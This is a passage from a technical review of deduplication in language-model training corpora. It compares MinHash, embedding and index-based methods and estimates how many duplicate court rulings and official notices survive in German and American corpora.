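The embedding model did well because Silcock and colleagues had trained it on labelled pairs of newspaper duplicates. The general-purpose model they started from, trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings, scored only 70, below MinHash-LSH. The trained model still tended to wrongly merge different articles about the same event, or an early report with a later update. When they applied it to modern news pages and patents from the C4 corpus, they set aside 34 very large clusters, which were mostly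 templates such as crime reports and obituaries. A hashing search at a threshold of 0.8 produced no clusters of that size.

Long documents are also difficult because the model reads only the first 512 tokens, which in a court ruling may cover little more than the names of the parties and the procedural history. The model could therefore mistake two different rulings with similar openings for copies, or miss a copy that has a long new preface.

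The embedding method is slower than MinHash-LSH but still practical, at least up to tens of millions of documents. On 10 million articles, it took 11 hours and 45 minutes on one graphics processor, while MinHash-LSH took 3 hours and 40 minutes, mostly on ordinary processors. Computing the embeddings took about 8 hours and 40 minutes, and this time grows in proportion to the number of documents. Comparing every pair took another three hours, which grows with the square of that number. For 12.7 billion documents, the comparisons would take one graphics processor more than 500 years, so at that size the embedding method would also need a way to avoid comparing every pair.

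Loosening the bands to catch noisy copies also raises the risk of false matches. The MinHash-LSH run on those 10 million articles used 15 bands of 2 hashes, which gives a pair with a similarity of 0.3 a 76% chance of matching, but also gives a pair at 0.1 a 14% chance. It estimated that a reprinted article appeared 11.6 times on average, compared with 6.3 from the annotators and 6.4 from the embedding model, so false matches had probably inflated the clusters.

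### Splitting a corpus into shards

Only one of the three deduplication steps in *Olmo 3*, the removal of exact copies, covered the whole corpus at once, although the paper presents its tools as a way to deduplicate globally. The MinHash step split the 12.7 billion documents into 32 shards of about equal size and searched each shard separately, so it missed near-duplicates that were in different shards.

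The paper doesn't explain how the builders assigned documents to shards. If they did it at random, two given copies land in the same shard with probability 1/32, or about 3%. If there are c near-copies of a document and the search within each shard is perfect, one copy survives in every shard that received any. The chance that a shard received none is (31/32)^c, so the expected number of survivors is 32 × (1 − (31/32)^c).

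| Near-copies in the corpus | Expected survivors | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 13% |
| 100 | 30.7 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 97% |

Deduplicating within random shards removes most copies of a text that appears thousands of times, but it misses most duplicates of documents that exist in only two or three versions, as a court ruling might if several legal databases carry it. The MinHash step in *Olmo 3* removed about 23% of the documents. If every near-duplicate had been one of a pair, random shards would have let it remove only 1.6%, so either most of the removed documents came from large clusters or documents weren't assigned to shards at random. Assigning them by website, for example, would have kept copies on the same site together but separated most syndicated copies.

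A later experiment suggests that many near-duplicates did survive. In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) took about 2.5 billion documents from the pool that the *Olmo 3* team had released after deduplication. They split these documents into 100 batches of 25 million and searched each batch for copies of documents in that batch or any earlier one. The search removed about 2% of the first batch and about 40% of the last. The number of copies within a batch stayed roughly constant, so the increase came from matches with earlier batches.

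The 40% applies only to the final batches, and the share for the whole run was lower. It also includes some false matches, because Yang and colleagues did not check candidates by exact similarity. If they used 16 bands of 8, as in their other tests, two documents with a similarity of 0.5 have a 6% chance of matching. But a page built from a common template may have 50 earlier documents this similar to it, and the chance of matching at least one of them is then about 95%, if the matches are independent. It is therefore unclear how much of the 40% consists of genuine copies.

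A builder can keep the shards and still compare documents across all of them by searching every pair of shards together, as *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes for Nordic text. With 32 shards, this takes 496 searches, each over twice as much text, or about 31 times the work of searching each shard once. The builder must then join the results, because each search covers only two shards and a cluster may span more.

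Another option is to split up the band values instead of the documents. If each band value takes 8 bytes, the values for 26 bands across 12.7 billion documents take up about 2.6 terabytes. A program can sort these values on disk and find every match in the corpus without holding all the documents in memory.

### Corpora that keep growing

Common Crawl adds between 3 and 5 billion pages a month, according to Khan and colleagues. To add them to a dataset, its builder can repeat the whole search for near-duplicates each time, or keep an index of the old documents and check only the new ones against it. The usual kind of index becomes very large, and in a test by Yang and colleagues it exceeded a 900-gibibyte memory limit after 174 million documents.

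Khan and colleagues' LSHBloom replaces the index with one Bloom filter per band. A new document counts as a duplicate if any of its bands is already in the corresponding filter. On 39 million scientific papers, LSHBloom took 3 hours and 11 gigabytes of disk, compared with 37 hours and more than 200 gigabytes for the ordinary index. In their smaller benchmark, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

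The saving limits what a builder can do with a match, and the accuracy figures do not measure this. The filter records that some earlier document had a given band, but not which one, so the builder cannot check a match by exact similarity, list the members of a cluster or keep any copy but the first to arrive. The builder must also fix the size of the filters in advance, and Yang and colleagues found that false matches increased once a corpus outgrew them.

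FOLD, from Bore and colleagues, keeps a graph that links each document to its most similar neighbours. To check a new document, the program moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the most similar one it can find, stopping after a limited number of steps. Plain MinHash similarity guides this search poorly because most of the documents nearby get the same low score, so FOLD converts each signature into a row of 4,096 bits and compares those. With 30 million documents, FOLD found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that MinHash-LSH had found, while the same kind of graph with plain MinHash similarity found between 10% and 82%, depending on the dataset. Bore and colleagues credit the improvement to accidental collisions between bits, which break the ties, but it isn't obvious why random tie-breaking should lead towards the right document.

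Those percentages are relative to a method that itself found 92% of near-duplicates in the smaller test. If that rate still holds at 30 million documents, FOLD is only certain to have found about 86% to 89% of the true total. FOLD processed at most 551 documents per second at that size, and at that rate one machine would need about two months to process 3 billion new pages. It also has to keep its graph in memory. Yang and colleagues could not test FOLD because its code was not public, but a similar graph exceeded their memory limit after 449 million documents.

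PUFFER, which Yang and colleagues developed at the AI company Zyphra, stores the band values as sorted lists on disk. With 16 bands, it needs 128 bytes per document. It added a billion documents to its index in 1.75 hours, excluding the time to compute the signatures. The full process, from raw files to a cleaned corpus, took about five hours on eight machines for the 2.5 billion documents from the *Olmo 3* pool.

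PUFFER makes almost exactly the same decisions as ordinary MinHash-LSH, so the same probability formula gives its recall, which is about 95% for a pair with a similarity of 0.8 when using 16 bands of 8 hashes. The test that confirmed this used pairs with a similarity of 0.9 or 0, which any reasonable setting separates easily.

PUFFER does not build linked clusters, partly because common boilerplate would create enormous ones. Chains can still cause losses because its index keeps the band values of documents it removed as copies of earlier ones. Suppose the eleven versions from the earlier example arrive in successive releases. PUFFER will probably remove the second version because it matches the first, then the third because it matches the second, and so on, with about a 97% chance of each match. By the eleventh release, it may discard a document that has nothing in common with the first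 version, the only one in the corpus. FOLD compares new documents only with those it has kept, so at its threshold of 0.7 it would normally keep the third version.

Yang and colleagues keep those values so that a builder can withdraw a dataset, for instance after a licence dispute, without rebuilding the index. In their tests, a withdrawal took between 2 milliseconds and 6 minutes. Withdrawing a dataset does not restore documents that the program had rejected as copies of the withdrawn ones. If a case-law publisher pulled its collection, rulings that also came from other sources would be missing until the builder processed those sources again.

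## How often does the same court ruling or official notice enter a corpus twice?

German federal court rulings are often published both in a central federal database and on the courts' own websites, according to the European e-Justice Portal. Private projects then collect the texts for research. No study seems to have counted how many rulings reach a training corpus by more than one of these routes. However, figures published with a German corpus and an American one allow a rough estimate.

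### Court rulings in the German Commons

*The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources. About 250,000 of its court rulings come from Open Legal Data, a platform that collects decisions from German courts at all levels. The corpus also includes dedicated collections for six federal courts. The Constitutional Court has two, one covering its decisions in general and the other its official reports. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, also has two, one of which covers only twentieth-century criminal rulings.

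An appendix gives the size of every source before and after deduplication. The table shows the court collections and the main sources of official documents, with percentages calculated from the paper's figures.

| Source | Tokens before (millions) | Tokens after (millions) | Tokens removed | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Legal Data | 2,160 | 1,916 | 11% | 0.4% |
| Federal Court of Justice | 317 | 293 | 8% | 0.8% |
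| Federal Court of Justice, criminal, 20th century | 99 | 93 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Federal Patent Court | 201 | 185 | 8% | 0.1% |
| Federal Administrative Court | 143 | 123 | 14% | under 0.1% |
| Federal Finance Court | 70 | 68 | 3% | none |
| Constitutional Court, decisions | 66 | 40 | 40% | 10% |
| Constitutional Court, official reports | 25 | 24 | 1% | none |
| Federal Labour Court | 60 | 48 | 20% | none |
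| EUR-Lex (EU laws) | 201 | 201 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| EuroVoc (EU publications) | 3,136 | 1,988 | 37% | 42% |
| German parliament, printed papers | 889 | 529 | 40% | 38% |
| EU procurement notices | 197 | 111 | 44% | 6% |

These figures don't fit the paper's own summary, which states that deduplication removed only 2.7% of the text, mostly from web and news sources, and that other domains showed "minimal duplication". The 2.7% is a share of the 304.6 billion tokens that the builders started with. Before deduplication, they discarded almost half of those tokens, largely because the text was not German. Deduplication removed 5.2% of the remaining text.

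The loss rates by domain are almost the reverse of the summary. Totalled across sources, web text lost 2% and news 5%, while legal text lost 10.5%, political text (which includes EuroVoc) lost 31%, and the economic domain, which consists entirely of procurement notices, lost 44%. Web and news account for 73% of the documents that disappeared altogether, because those domains contain so many documents, but for only about half of the tokens.

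### Rulings with passages missing

Gienapp and colleagues looked for duplicate paragraphs rather than whole documents. They split each document at its line breaks, treated two paragraphs as duplicates if 80% of their 20-word sequences were identical, and kept only one of them. A document was removed only if it lost every paragraph. This is why Open Legal Data could lose 244 million tokens but only about 900 of its 251,000 rulings, and why the Labour Court collection lost a fifth of its text but no documents.

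The remaining rulings have gaps. If a hundred rulings contain the same paragraph on the standard of review, it remains in only one. A ruling that quotes a long passage from the Constitutional Court may lose the quotation but keep the sentences that apply it to the case. The datasheet published with the corpus warns that this step may alter texts, but a model trained on them gets no indication of where a paragraph is missing.

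Removing standard appeal instructions can explain only a small part of Open Legal Data's loss. Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation and Processing of German Court Decisions from Open Legal Data*, found a separate section with such instructions in only 8,335 of 251,038 decisions. Even at 300 tokens each, these sections would total 2.5 million tokens, about 1% of the loss.

Paragraph-level removal can also miss real copies. A paragraph of 100 words has 81 runs of 20 words, and changing one word near the middle alters 20 of them. That leaves 61 matching runs, or 75%, so the program keeps both versions. The same one-word change has this effect in any paragraph shorter than 119 words. A paragraph of fewer than 20 words has no such runs, and the paper does not describe how the program treats it.

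Line breaks also affect how many runs match. Suppose one provider prints a passage as four paragraphs of 50 words each and another prints it as a single paragraph. Each short paragraph has 31 runs of 20 words, for a total of 124, while the long paragraph has 181. At most 69% of the long paragraph's runs can therefore match, although the wording is identical.

Differences like these are likely between Open Legal Data and the court collections. Darji and colleagues describe the platform's decision texts as HTML with varying structures. A section heading, for example, may appear as a normal word or with a space between every letter. Anonymisation is probably less of a problem in Germany than in the earlier example of two publishers who treat names differently. According to Open Legal Data's *Court Decision Dataset* (2019), the responsible court anonymises each decision, so later publishers should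 start from the same wording.

A second copy of a ruling may therefore be removed entirely, kept whole, or reduced to the few paragraphs that did not match. The document counts in the appendix do not distinguish between the last two cases.

### How many federal rulings are in the corpus twice?

The answer depends on how many federal rulings Open Legal Data contains. The German Commons seems to use the platform's October 2022 release, because the number of documents matches the 251,038 decisions that Darji and colleagues took from that release. No breakdown by court is available for it, but federal counts are available for 2019 and 2026. In 2019, the platform had 31,267 federal decisions out of 104,763. Open Legal Data's *May 2026 Dataset Available* (2026) lists 56,361 out of 423,941. If the platform only added decisions between those releases, the 2022 release has between 31,267 and 56,361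 federal rulings, or 12% to 22% of its total.

Most of these probably have a counterpart in the dedicated collections, which contain about 162,000 federal rulings, excluding the twentieth-century criminal cases and the official reports. Some will not, because the German Commons has no collection for the Federal Social Court and the collections stop at different dates. The one for the Labour Court is from August 2020.

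On the cautious assumption that only half of the 31,267 rulings have a counterpart, there would be about 15,600 pairs. Only about 2,500 documents disappeared from all the court sources combined, including Open Legal Data, so at least five out of six pairs would still have both documents in the finished corpus, whole or in part.

A federal ruling in the dedicated collections has about 5,300 tokens on average, so the federal rulings in Open Legal Data would have between 165 and 300 million. The court sources lost 351 million tokens altogether. These counts do not show whether the program deleted nearly all the duplicate text and left fragments behind, or missed most of the copies and deleted standard wording instead.

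The twentieth-century criminal rulings give some idea of how much standard wording contributes. They lost 6% of their text, although hardly any of them can also be in Open Legal Data, judging by its 2019 release, in which 99% of decisions dated from 2004 to 2018. If standard wording and internal repeats caused a 6% loss in every court source, they would account for about 190 million of the 351 million tokens. The other 160 million would be equivalent to about 30,000 federal rulings. This is a very rough estimate, and the rate varies from court to court, with the Finance Court collection losing only 3%.

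The two Constitutional Court collections overlap more visibly. Deduplication removed about 27 million tokens and 900 documents from the larger one, but almost nothing from the official reports. The program probably processed the official reports first and then deleted the same decisions from the larger collection. The official reports contain only about 24 million tokens, so some of the losses must have another source, such as overlap with Open Legal Data or standard wording.

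The larger collection lost 10% of its documents, while no other court source lost as much as 1%. Formatting may explain the difference. The same compiler, Fobbe, produced both Constitutional Court collections, so their texts probably have the same formatting, whereas copies from Open Legal Data went through a different process. If this is right, the method works better on copies from a single provider than on copies from separate ones.

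Combining the German Commons with other legal corpora would add more copies. A Hugging Face user has re-uploaded the October 2022 release unchanged, and Darji and colleagues have published a version divided into sections, with the appeal instructions in a separate field. Open Legal Data's *Legal Research* also lists a 689-gigabyte multilingual legal corpus that takes its German rulings from the platform. A developer who merged these would have the same rulings in several formats before adding any web pages.

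### European documents and procurement notices

Deduplication removed 178,000 of EuroVoc's 424,000 German documents, a far higher share than for any court source. Some of the removals may be due to overlap with EUR-Lex, the official collection of EU law, which is also in the corpus. But EUR-Lex has only about 65,000 documents there, so overlap can explain at most 65,000 of the removals. At least 113,000 removals, or 63%, must have another cause, most likely repeats within EuroVoc itself.

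EUR-Lex lost less than 0.1% of its text, which is surprisingly little for legislation. EU regulations, for example, end with a standard sentence saying that they are binding in their entirety and directly applicable in all member states. In German this sentence has 14 words, too few to fill a run of 20, so the program may have been unable to match it. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that EU laws contain little repetition.

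Procurement notices, in which public bodies invite bids or announce who won a contract, show the opposite pattern to EuroVoc. Those in the German Commons come from the online supplement to the EU's Official Journal. Deduplication removed 44% of their text but only 6% of the documents, and the average length fell from about 3,200 tokens to about 1,900. Most notices evidently contained some details of their own, such as the buyer or contract value, surrounded by text that also appeared elsewhere.

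Some of that text will be standard wording from forms, and some will be repeated details of the same contract, since a buyer may publish one notice to invite bids and another to announce the result. The appendix does not separate the two. The 44% therefore measures repeated passages, not the share of notices that entered the corpus twice. Comparing whole documents could have given a very different figure.

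### American case law

The non-profit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, the largest free database of US rulings, which combines several collections. It has over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 courts. Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources* lists Resource.org, Columbia, Harvard and the Law Library of Congress among its sources, and the organisation also collects new rulings directly from the courts. In 2013, it received more than 1.5 million opinions from the company Lawbox (Lissner, 2013, *Free Law Project Adds More than 1.5M Opinions to its Collection*).

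*Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law* (Price, 2026) quotes an announcement that Free Law Project added the historical case law digitised by Harvard's law library to its collection in 2024. Harvard had already published the same material as the Caselaw Access Project, so anyone who downloads both complete collections will get many rulings twice. The texts may not be identical, because Free Law Project reports making over a million corrections and enhancements to other providers' data. The two projects have also released a joint dataset of 8.3 million decisions, COLD Cases, described in LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?*

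The Common Pile, an English corpus of openly licensed text, combines the Caselaw Access Project's 40 million pages with about 900,000 cases that CourtListener scraped from 479 courts (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). The dataset's description, quoted by Willison (2025) in *common-pile/caselaw_access_project*, gives a total of 6.7 million cases. The 900,000 are about a tenth of CourtListener's holdings, so the builders seem to have left out most of the cases CourtListener took from other providers. This would have avoided much of the overlap, but a recent ruling could still appear twice, once from a court's website and once from a printed volume.

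Before training, Kandpal and colleagues searched a filtered version of the whole corpus for near-duplicates. They counted two documents as duplicates if more than 90% of their 20-word runs matched. A ruling of 2,000 words has 1,981 such runs, and ten well-spaced differences alter 200 of them, leaving 89.9% in common. One scanning error every 200 words would therefore be enough for the search to miss a copy. The paper does not report how many court rulings the search removed, so we can't convert the 6.7 million cases into a number of distinct rulings.

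### An estimate from K2-V2

The training data of *K2-V2* gives the most direct estimate of how many US rulings have copies. It includes FreeLaw, a collection of court opinions from Free Law Project, which LLM360 took from its earlier corpus, *TxT360*. LLM360 first removed what it describes as a large number of repeated entries across FreeLaw's successive releases. It then searched for near-duplicates across all sources and recorded whether each document it kept had copies.

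In the final training mix, FreeLaw documents without copies make up 0.298% of the text and those with copies make up 0.169%. Documents with copies are therefore 36% of the FreeLaw text. This overstates how common they are, because the builders gave them double weight. Without the double weighting, their share of the mix falls to 0.084%, which is about 22% of the FreeLaw text (0.084/(0.298 + 0.084)).

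| Source | Text with copies, as used in training | After removing the double weight |
|---|---|---|
| Old books (PG-19) | 58% | 41% |
| Court opinions (FreeLaw) | 36% | 22% |
| Scientific papers | 13% | 7% |
| European Parliament debates | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Questions and answers (StackExchange) | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| US patents | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The correction assumes that the builders otherwise treated the two groups of FreeLaw documents the same. This is worth checking because FreeLaw has 16.7 billion tokens in *TxT360* but accounts for about 57 billion of the 12.25 trillion training tokens. Doubling the weight of a fifth of the text would raise 16.7 billion only to about 20 billion, so the builders must also have repeated FreeLaw as a whole nearly three times. The 22% holds if they repeated both groups equally often.

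The figure is a share of text, not of rulings, so long opinions count for more. It also doesn't show where the copies were. Some were probably on web pages in Common Crawl and others in FreeLaw itself, since the search covered both. The figure excludes repeated entries that the builders had already removed from FreeLaw.

The true share of rulings with copies could be higher, because the search compared runs of 13 words and would have missed versions with many small differences. It seems to have missed many copies of StackExchange discussions, since only 1% of the site's text had a recorded copy even though many websites republish its questions. One reason may be that the builders reassembled each discussion from a database, with all its answers and comments, while a web page may show only some of them. But 22% could also be too high, because a few of the FreeLaw matches may be separate court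 orders with the same standard wording.

Rulings with very large numbers of copies are rare. LLM360 stores FreeLaw documents with more than 1,000 copies in a single file of 2.29 megabytes, about 0.003% of the collection's 71 gigabytes.

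## Why do some builders deduplicate across collections and others stop at each source?

LLM360 could count the copies of FreeLaw opinions because it searched its web snapshots and curated collections together. Many builders instead remove copies within each source and then merge the results. *SlimPajama-DC* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) calls this local deduplication. Global deduplication searches the merged corpus, so it also finds copies in different sources.

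### Practice since 2023

RedPajama, an English corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, combines Common Crawl pages with C4, GitHub code, books, arXiv papers, Wikipedia and StackExchange. Its builders deduplicated within each source. SlimPajama is the same corpus after deduplication across all sources, using 13-grams and a similarity threshold of 0.8. This deduplication removed 49.6% of the bytes and, together with a filter for very short documents, left 627 billion tokens.

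Most of the 49.6% reduction did not depend on searching across sources, although the figure is often cited as the benefit of doing so. Common Crawl accounts for about 93% of everything removed. It lost 64% of its bytes and GitHub lost 46%, while C4 lost 7% and no other source more than 2.3%. RedPajama's builders had processed the Common Crawl pages with a pipeline that matches only exact paragraphs, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). A search for near-duplicates inside Common Crawl alone would probably have found much of the same text.

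Shen and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 330 billion tokens each. Their best SlimPajama model averaged 40.0 on four benchmarks, against 38.0 for a model of the same size trained on RedPajama. They see this as support for global deduplication. However, the two models' training data also differed in the proportion taken from each source, and changing these proportions within SlimPajama produced averages from 37.6 to 40.0. The different proportions could therefore account for the entire gain.

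Two later corpora, one of them the Common Pile, follow SlimPajama's approach. Kandpal and colleagues say they searched for duplicates across all of the Common Pile's sources because duplicates harm model quality and increase memorisation. They then deliberately repeated small and high-quality sources, up to about six times in a trillion-token training run.

The company Reflection describes a similar process in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with its open-weight model Beam. One pipeline removes copies within sources and across the whole mixture. It compares content hashes, uses MinHash to find candidate pairs, and checks those pairs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. It drops the lower-ranked document in each matching pair, ranking them by source priority and document quality. For very long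 documents and highly repetitive clusters, Reflection sometimes skips the edit-distance check to save time. Templated notices would be removed even with the check, since two 204-word notices that differ in four words are only about 2% different.

Exact matching reduced Beam's web data from 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion documents. Reflection then divided these documents by subject and removed near-duplicates within each part, which eliminated another 52.6% of the tokens in the four parts it reports. The final mixture has 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and training used them 1.73 times on average.

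Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb, a corpus of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, one snapshot at a time. Its multilingual successor FineWeb-2, described in *FineWeb2* (2025), went back to deduplicating across all snapshots, separately for each language. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which covers European Portuguese web text, still deduplicates each of its collections independently.

| Corpus | Searched together | What counts as a copy | Copies that can remain |
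|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | Each source | Exact paragraphs, for Common Crawl pages | Near-duplicates, and copies in other sources |
| SlimPajama | All sources | Similarity of about 0.8, using 13-grams | Versions with many small differences |
| FineWeb | Each snapshot | Similarity of about 0.75, using five-word shingles | One per snapshot |
| FineWeb-2 | All snapshots, by language | Same as FineWeb | Versions below the threshold |
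| Common Pile | All sources | Over 90% of 20-grams shared | Versions with a few scattered differences |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* | Each collection | MinHash match | One per collection |
| Beam | All sources | MinHash match, usually checked by edit distance | Pairs that MinHash misses |

*Olmo 3* falls between these approaches, with a global search for exact copies and separate shards for near-duplicates.

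### Reasons to stop at the source

Shen and colleagues explain that builders usually deduplicate each source separately because it is simpler and needs fewer resources. The standard MinHash software ran out of memory on RedPajama, and their improved version still needed 1.4 terabytes of memory at its peak.

A builder with less memory can work in two stages, as *Gaperon* (2025) describes for a French web corpus. The team divided 3.5 trillion tokens into ten parts and deduplicated each part, which left 2 trillion. It then merged the parts and deduplicated again, which removed about 59% of the remaining tokens and left 822 billion.

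Limited memory is a weaker reason to stop at each source than it was in 2023, because builders can now use disk-based indexes such as PUFFER. But deduplicating across collections still requires converting all the sources to one format and maintaining the index.

Local deduplication also makes it easier to add a source late, because the new collection doesn't change the existing ones. With global deduplication, a new source that ranks above the others can displace documents from all of them, so the builder has to recheck sizes and proportions. Reflection designed Beam's pipeline to run regularly as new data comes in, and accepted some false matches in return for speed. If valuable data arrives after training has begun, Reflection changes only the part of the training sequence that the model hasn't yet seen.

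Some builders want each source to stay complete. If a global search keeps the web copy of a court ruling and deletes the copy in a case-law collection, anyone who later uses only the case-law collection will be missing that ruling. Source priorities can reduce this problem. *K2-V2*, for example, keeps curated documents over Common Crawl pages and newer documents over older ones. But if two curated collections contain the same ruling, one of them will still lose it.

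The right choice may also depend on what the corpus is for. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state-media articles taken from web corpora used to train language models. To study what models are exposed to, its compilers keep FineWeb's repeated copies. To search the articles, they keep only the latest version at each web address, which reduces the English part from 79 million to 21 million.

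The multilingual part shrinks only from 39 million to 37 million, presumably because it comes from FineWeb-2, which had already been deduplicated across snapshots. The English articles averaged nearly four copies per address because state-media pages tend to stay unchanged between crawls. Published court rulings rarely change either, so those on public web pages are likely to be duplicated in FineWeb too.

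### FineWeb's experiments

The reasons above are practical, and better tools could remove most of them. Penedo and colleagues gave a different kind of reason. They reported that global deduplication produced a worse training corpus.

They tested each version of their data by training small models, with 1.71 billion parameters each, that differed only in the data. For each version, they trained two models on different random samples with different starting parameters, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Most tests of filters used about 28 billion tokens, but some deduplication tests used 350 billion.

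After basic filtering, the 96 snapshots contained about 36 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated them globally, starting with the newest snapshot and working backwards. They removed any document that matched one in the same snapshot or in a newer one. This left 4 trillion tokens, and the oldest snapshots lost 90% or more of their text.

A model trained on 350 billion of these tokens scored barely higher than one trained on data with no deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. Deduplicating each snapshot separately kept 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on that data matched the RefinedWeb model.

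They then tried to remove more copies from the 20 trillion tokens with methods they called "lighter", which were only light in the sense of being simpler:

| Method applied across all snapshots | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one document per web address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| Keep one copy of each repeated line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| Same, but only for lines of at least ten words, then drop documents with fewer than three sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |
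| Keep one copy of each repeated run of three lines, ignoring differences in numbers | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |

Models trained on any of the four corpora were worse than models trained on the 20 trillion tokens the corpora came from. The line-based methods may have done damage by leaving gaps in the text, but gaps can't explain the result of keeping one document per URL, which leaves every remaining document intact.

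Heavy deduplication does not always hurt models. RefinedWeb, the corpus that FineWeb's builders were trying to match, was itself heavily deduplicated. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an aggressive MinHash search, the removal of exact repeated passages, and a further step across crawls. It also reports that a less thorough MinHash search produced worse models.

### What survived in the old snapshots

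To find out why global deduplication had failed, Penedo and colleagues examined a snapshot from late 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on a sample of that text and another on a sample of the text that had been kept. Each sample was 28 billion tokens, according to the online account of the project by Hugging Face, the company where they built the corpus.

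The model trained on the removed text was better than the one trained on the text that was kept. When the researchers read samples, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text in the pages that were kept. Hugging Face also measured the share of characters in duplicated lines, which was about 0.6% when the 2013 snapshot was deduplicated alone and 1% after global deduplication. A snapshot from 2015 showed a similar increase.

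Hugging Face suggests that a page with no near-copy in any other snapshot tends to be a bad page. Useful pages stay online, so the crawler finds them again, and deduplication that starts with the newest snapshot deletes the older copies. This leaves the old snapshots with pages that nobody kept online. Hugging Face also suggests that deduplication helps mainly by removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 does harm.

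*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) confirms the first step of this explanation, that deduplication can remove most of an old snapshot. The corpus's builders also kept the newest copy of each page. Fewer than 40% of their pages from before February 2023 survived, and fewer than 20% of those from around 2020. These figures don't measure the quality of the pages that were left.

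But the emptying of old snapshots can't explain the harm to the model. If the search had started with the oldest snapshot, pages that appear in many snapshots would have survived there and been removed from the newer ones. The complete corpus would still contain about one version of each page, and a random sample from it would have nearly the same mixture.

Global deduplication changes the mixture by counting every page once. Suppose 1,000 lasting pages each appear in ten snapshots, while 5,000 short-lived pages appear in one snapshot each. Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves 15,000 documents, of which 67% are copies of the lasting pages. Global deduplication leaves 6,000, of which 17% are lasting pages. If lasting pages are better on average, the global corpus is worse, whichever copies the builder keeps. Keeping one document per web address also removes the extra weight of repeatedly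 crawled pages, and the failure of that method supports this version of the explanation.

*FineWeb2* checks this more directly. Its builders deduplicated globally but recorded how many copies of each surviving document they had found. They then ran their quality filters and compared the share of documents removed at each copy count. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the pages without copies and the most heavily copied pages. They removed the smallest share of pages with a moderate number of copies. The pattern was similar in most of the other languages they checked.

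A filter measures quality imperfectly, but its results closely matched those of models trained separately on pages with different copy counts. This agreement supports the claim that pages without copies are worse than average. It also suggests that weighting documents by copy count after a global search for duplicates, as *K2-V2* does, could keep the benefits of both approaches.

The same paper tested global deduplication on 350 billion tokens per language and found that it generally improved the models, though the gain varied and was close to zero for some languages. The gain had no clear relationship to the amount of text available in a language. This doesn't contradict FineWeb's result, because the paper compared global deduplication with no deduplication, not with deduplicating each snapshot separately.

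### When does global removal help?

Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMUS*, reached the opposite conclusion using FineWeb's own data. They trained a classifier to recognise cybersecurity text and applied it to FineWeb. The selected pages contained many copies, which they attributed to FineWeb's deduplicating each snapshot separately.

For their experiment, they deduplicated the 1.21 billion tokens with the highest scores, which left 0.23 billion. As a control, they drew 0.23 billion tokens at random from the same 1.21 billion. They then further trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set for two epochs, or complete passes through the data. The copy trained on the deduplicated set did clearly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

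The control contained less distinct text. On average, each distinct text had about five copies, and the control included 19% of all copies. If every text had exactly five copies, the chance that none of a text's copies entered the control would be 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35. The control would then contain only 65% of the distinct texts, and the model would train on each of those about three times instead of twice. If the number of copies varied between texts, the control would contain even fewer distinct texts.

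FineWeb's tests, by contrast, used samples of 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of a 20-trillion-token corpus. A page with copies in ten snapshots has about a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample more than once. So the per-snapshot model was trained on few repeats of most pages, and the comparison mainly measured which kinds of page were in the mixture. Penedo and colleagues recognised the problem and simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots. They found that a sample of one billion tokens would still contain almost no repeats.

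In a test that falls between the two, Wang and colleagues applied a global MinHash search to a version of FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and trained models with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The average score on eight benchmarks fell from 51.89 to 51.51, a difference small enough to be noise.

| Test | Tokens before global removal | Tokens after | Tokens used in training | Passes over the deduplicated text | Effect of global removal |
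|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 20 trillion | 4 trillion | 350 billion | 0.09 | Worse |
| Wang and colleagues | 6.28 trillion | 1.01 trillion | 295 billion | 0.29 | About the same |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.21 billion | 0.23 billion | 0.46 billion | 2 | Better |

The FineWeb row compares the globally deduplicated corpus with separately deduplicated snapshots, not with the raw text. The pattern could be explained by how much of the corpus is used in training. When training uses only a small part of a corpus, copies rarely repeat within the sample, so removing them mostly changes the mix of text. Copies matter more when training uses all of a small corpus, because they take the place of text the model could have learned from.

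But three tests can't establish this, because they also differ in filtering. The cybersecurity classifier and the educational filter had already removed many of the junk pages that global deduplication would otherwise have given more weight. Hugging Face noted that better filtering might weaken the effect it had found. Yu and colleagues' experiment covered only their strictest selection, but their final dataset used a looser one of 2.57 billion deduplicated tokens.

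Tokpanov and colleagues also saw only a small effect when they removed the internal copies from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They suggest that training on either corpus is like making two to five passes over a much smaller one, which does little harm to models of moderate size. They also suggest that deduplication helped earlier corpora mainly by removing spam, which modern filters remove anyway. They warn that copies may do more harm to larger models, which memorise more readily.

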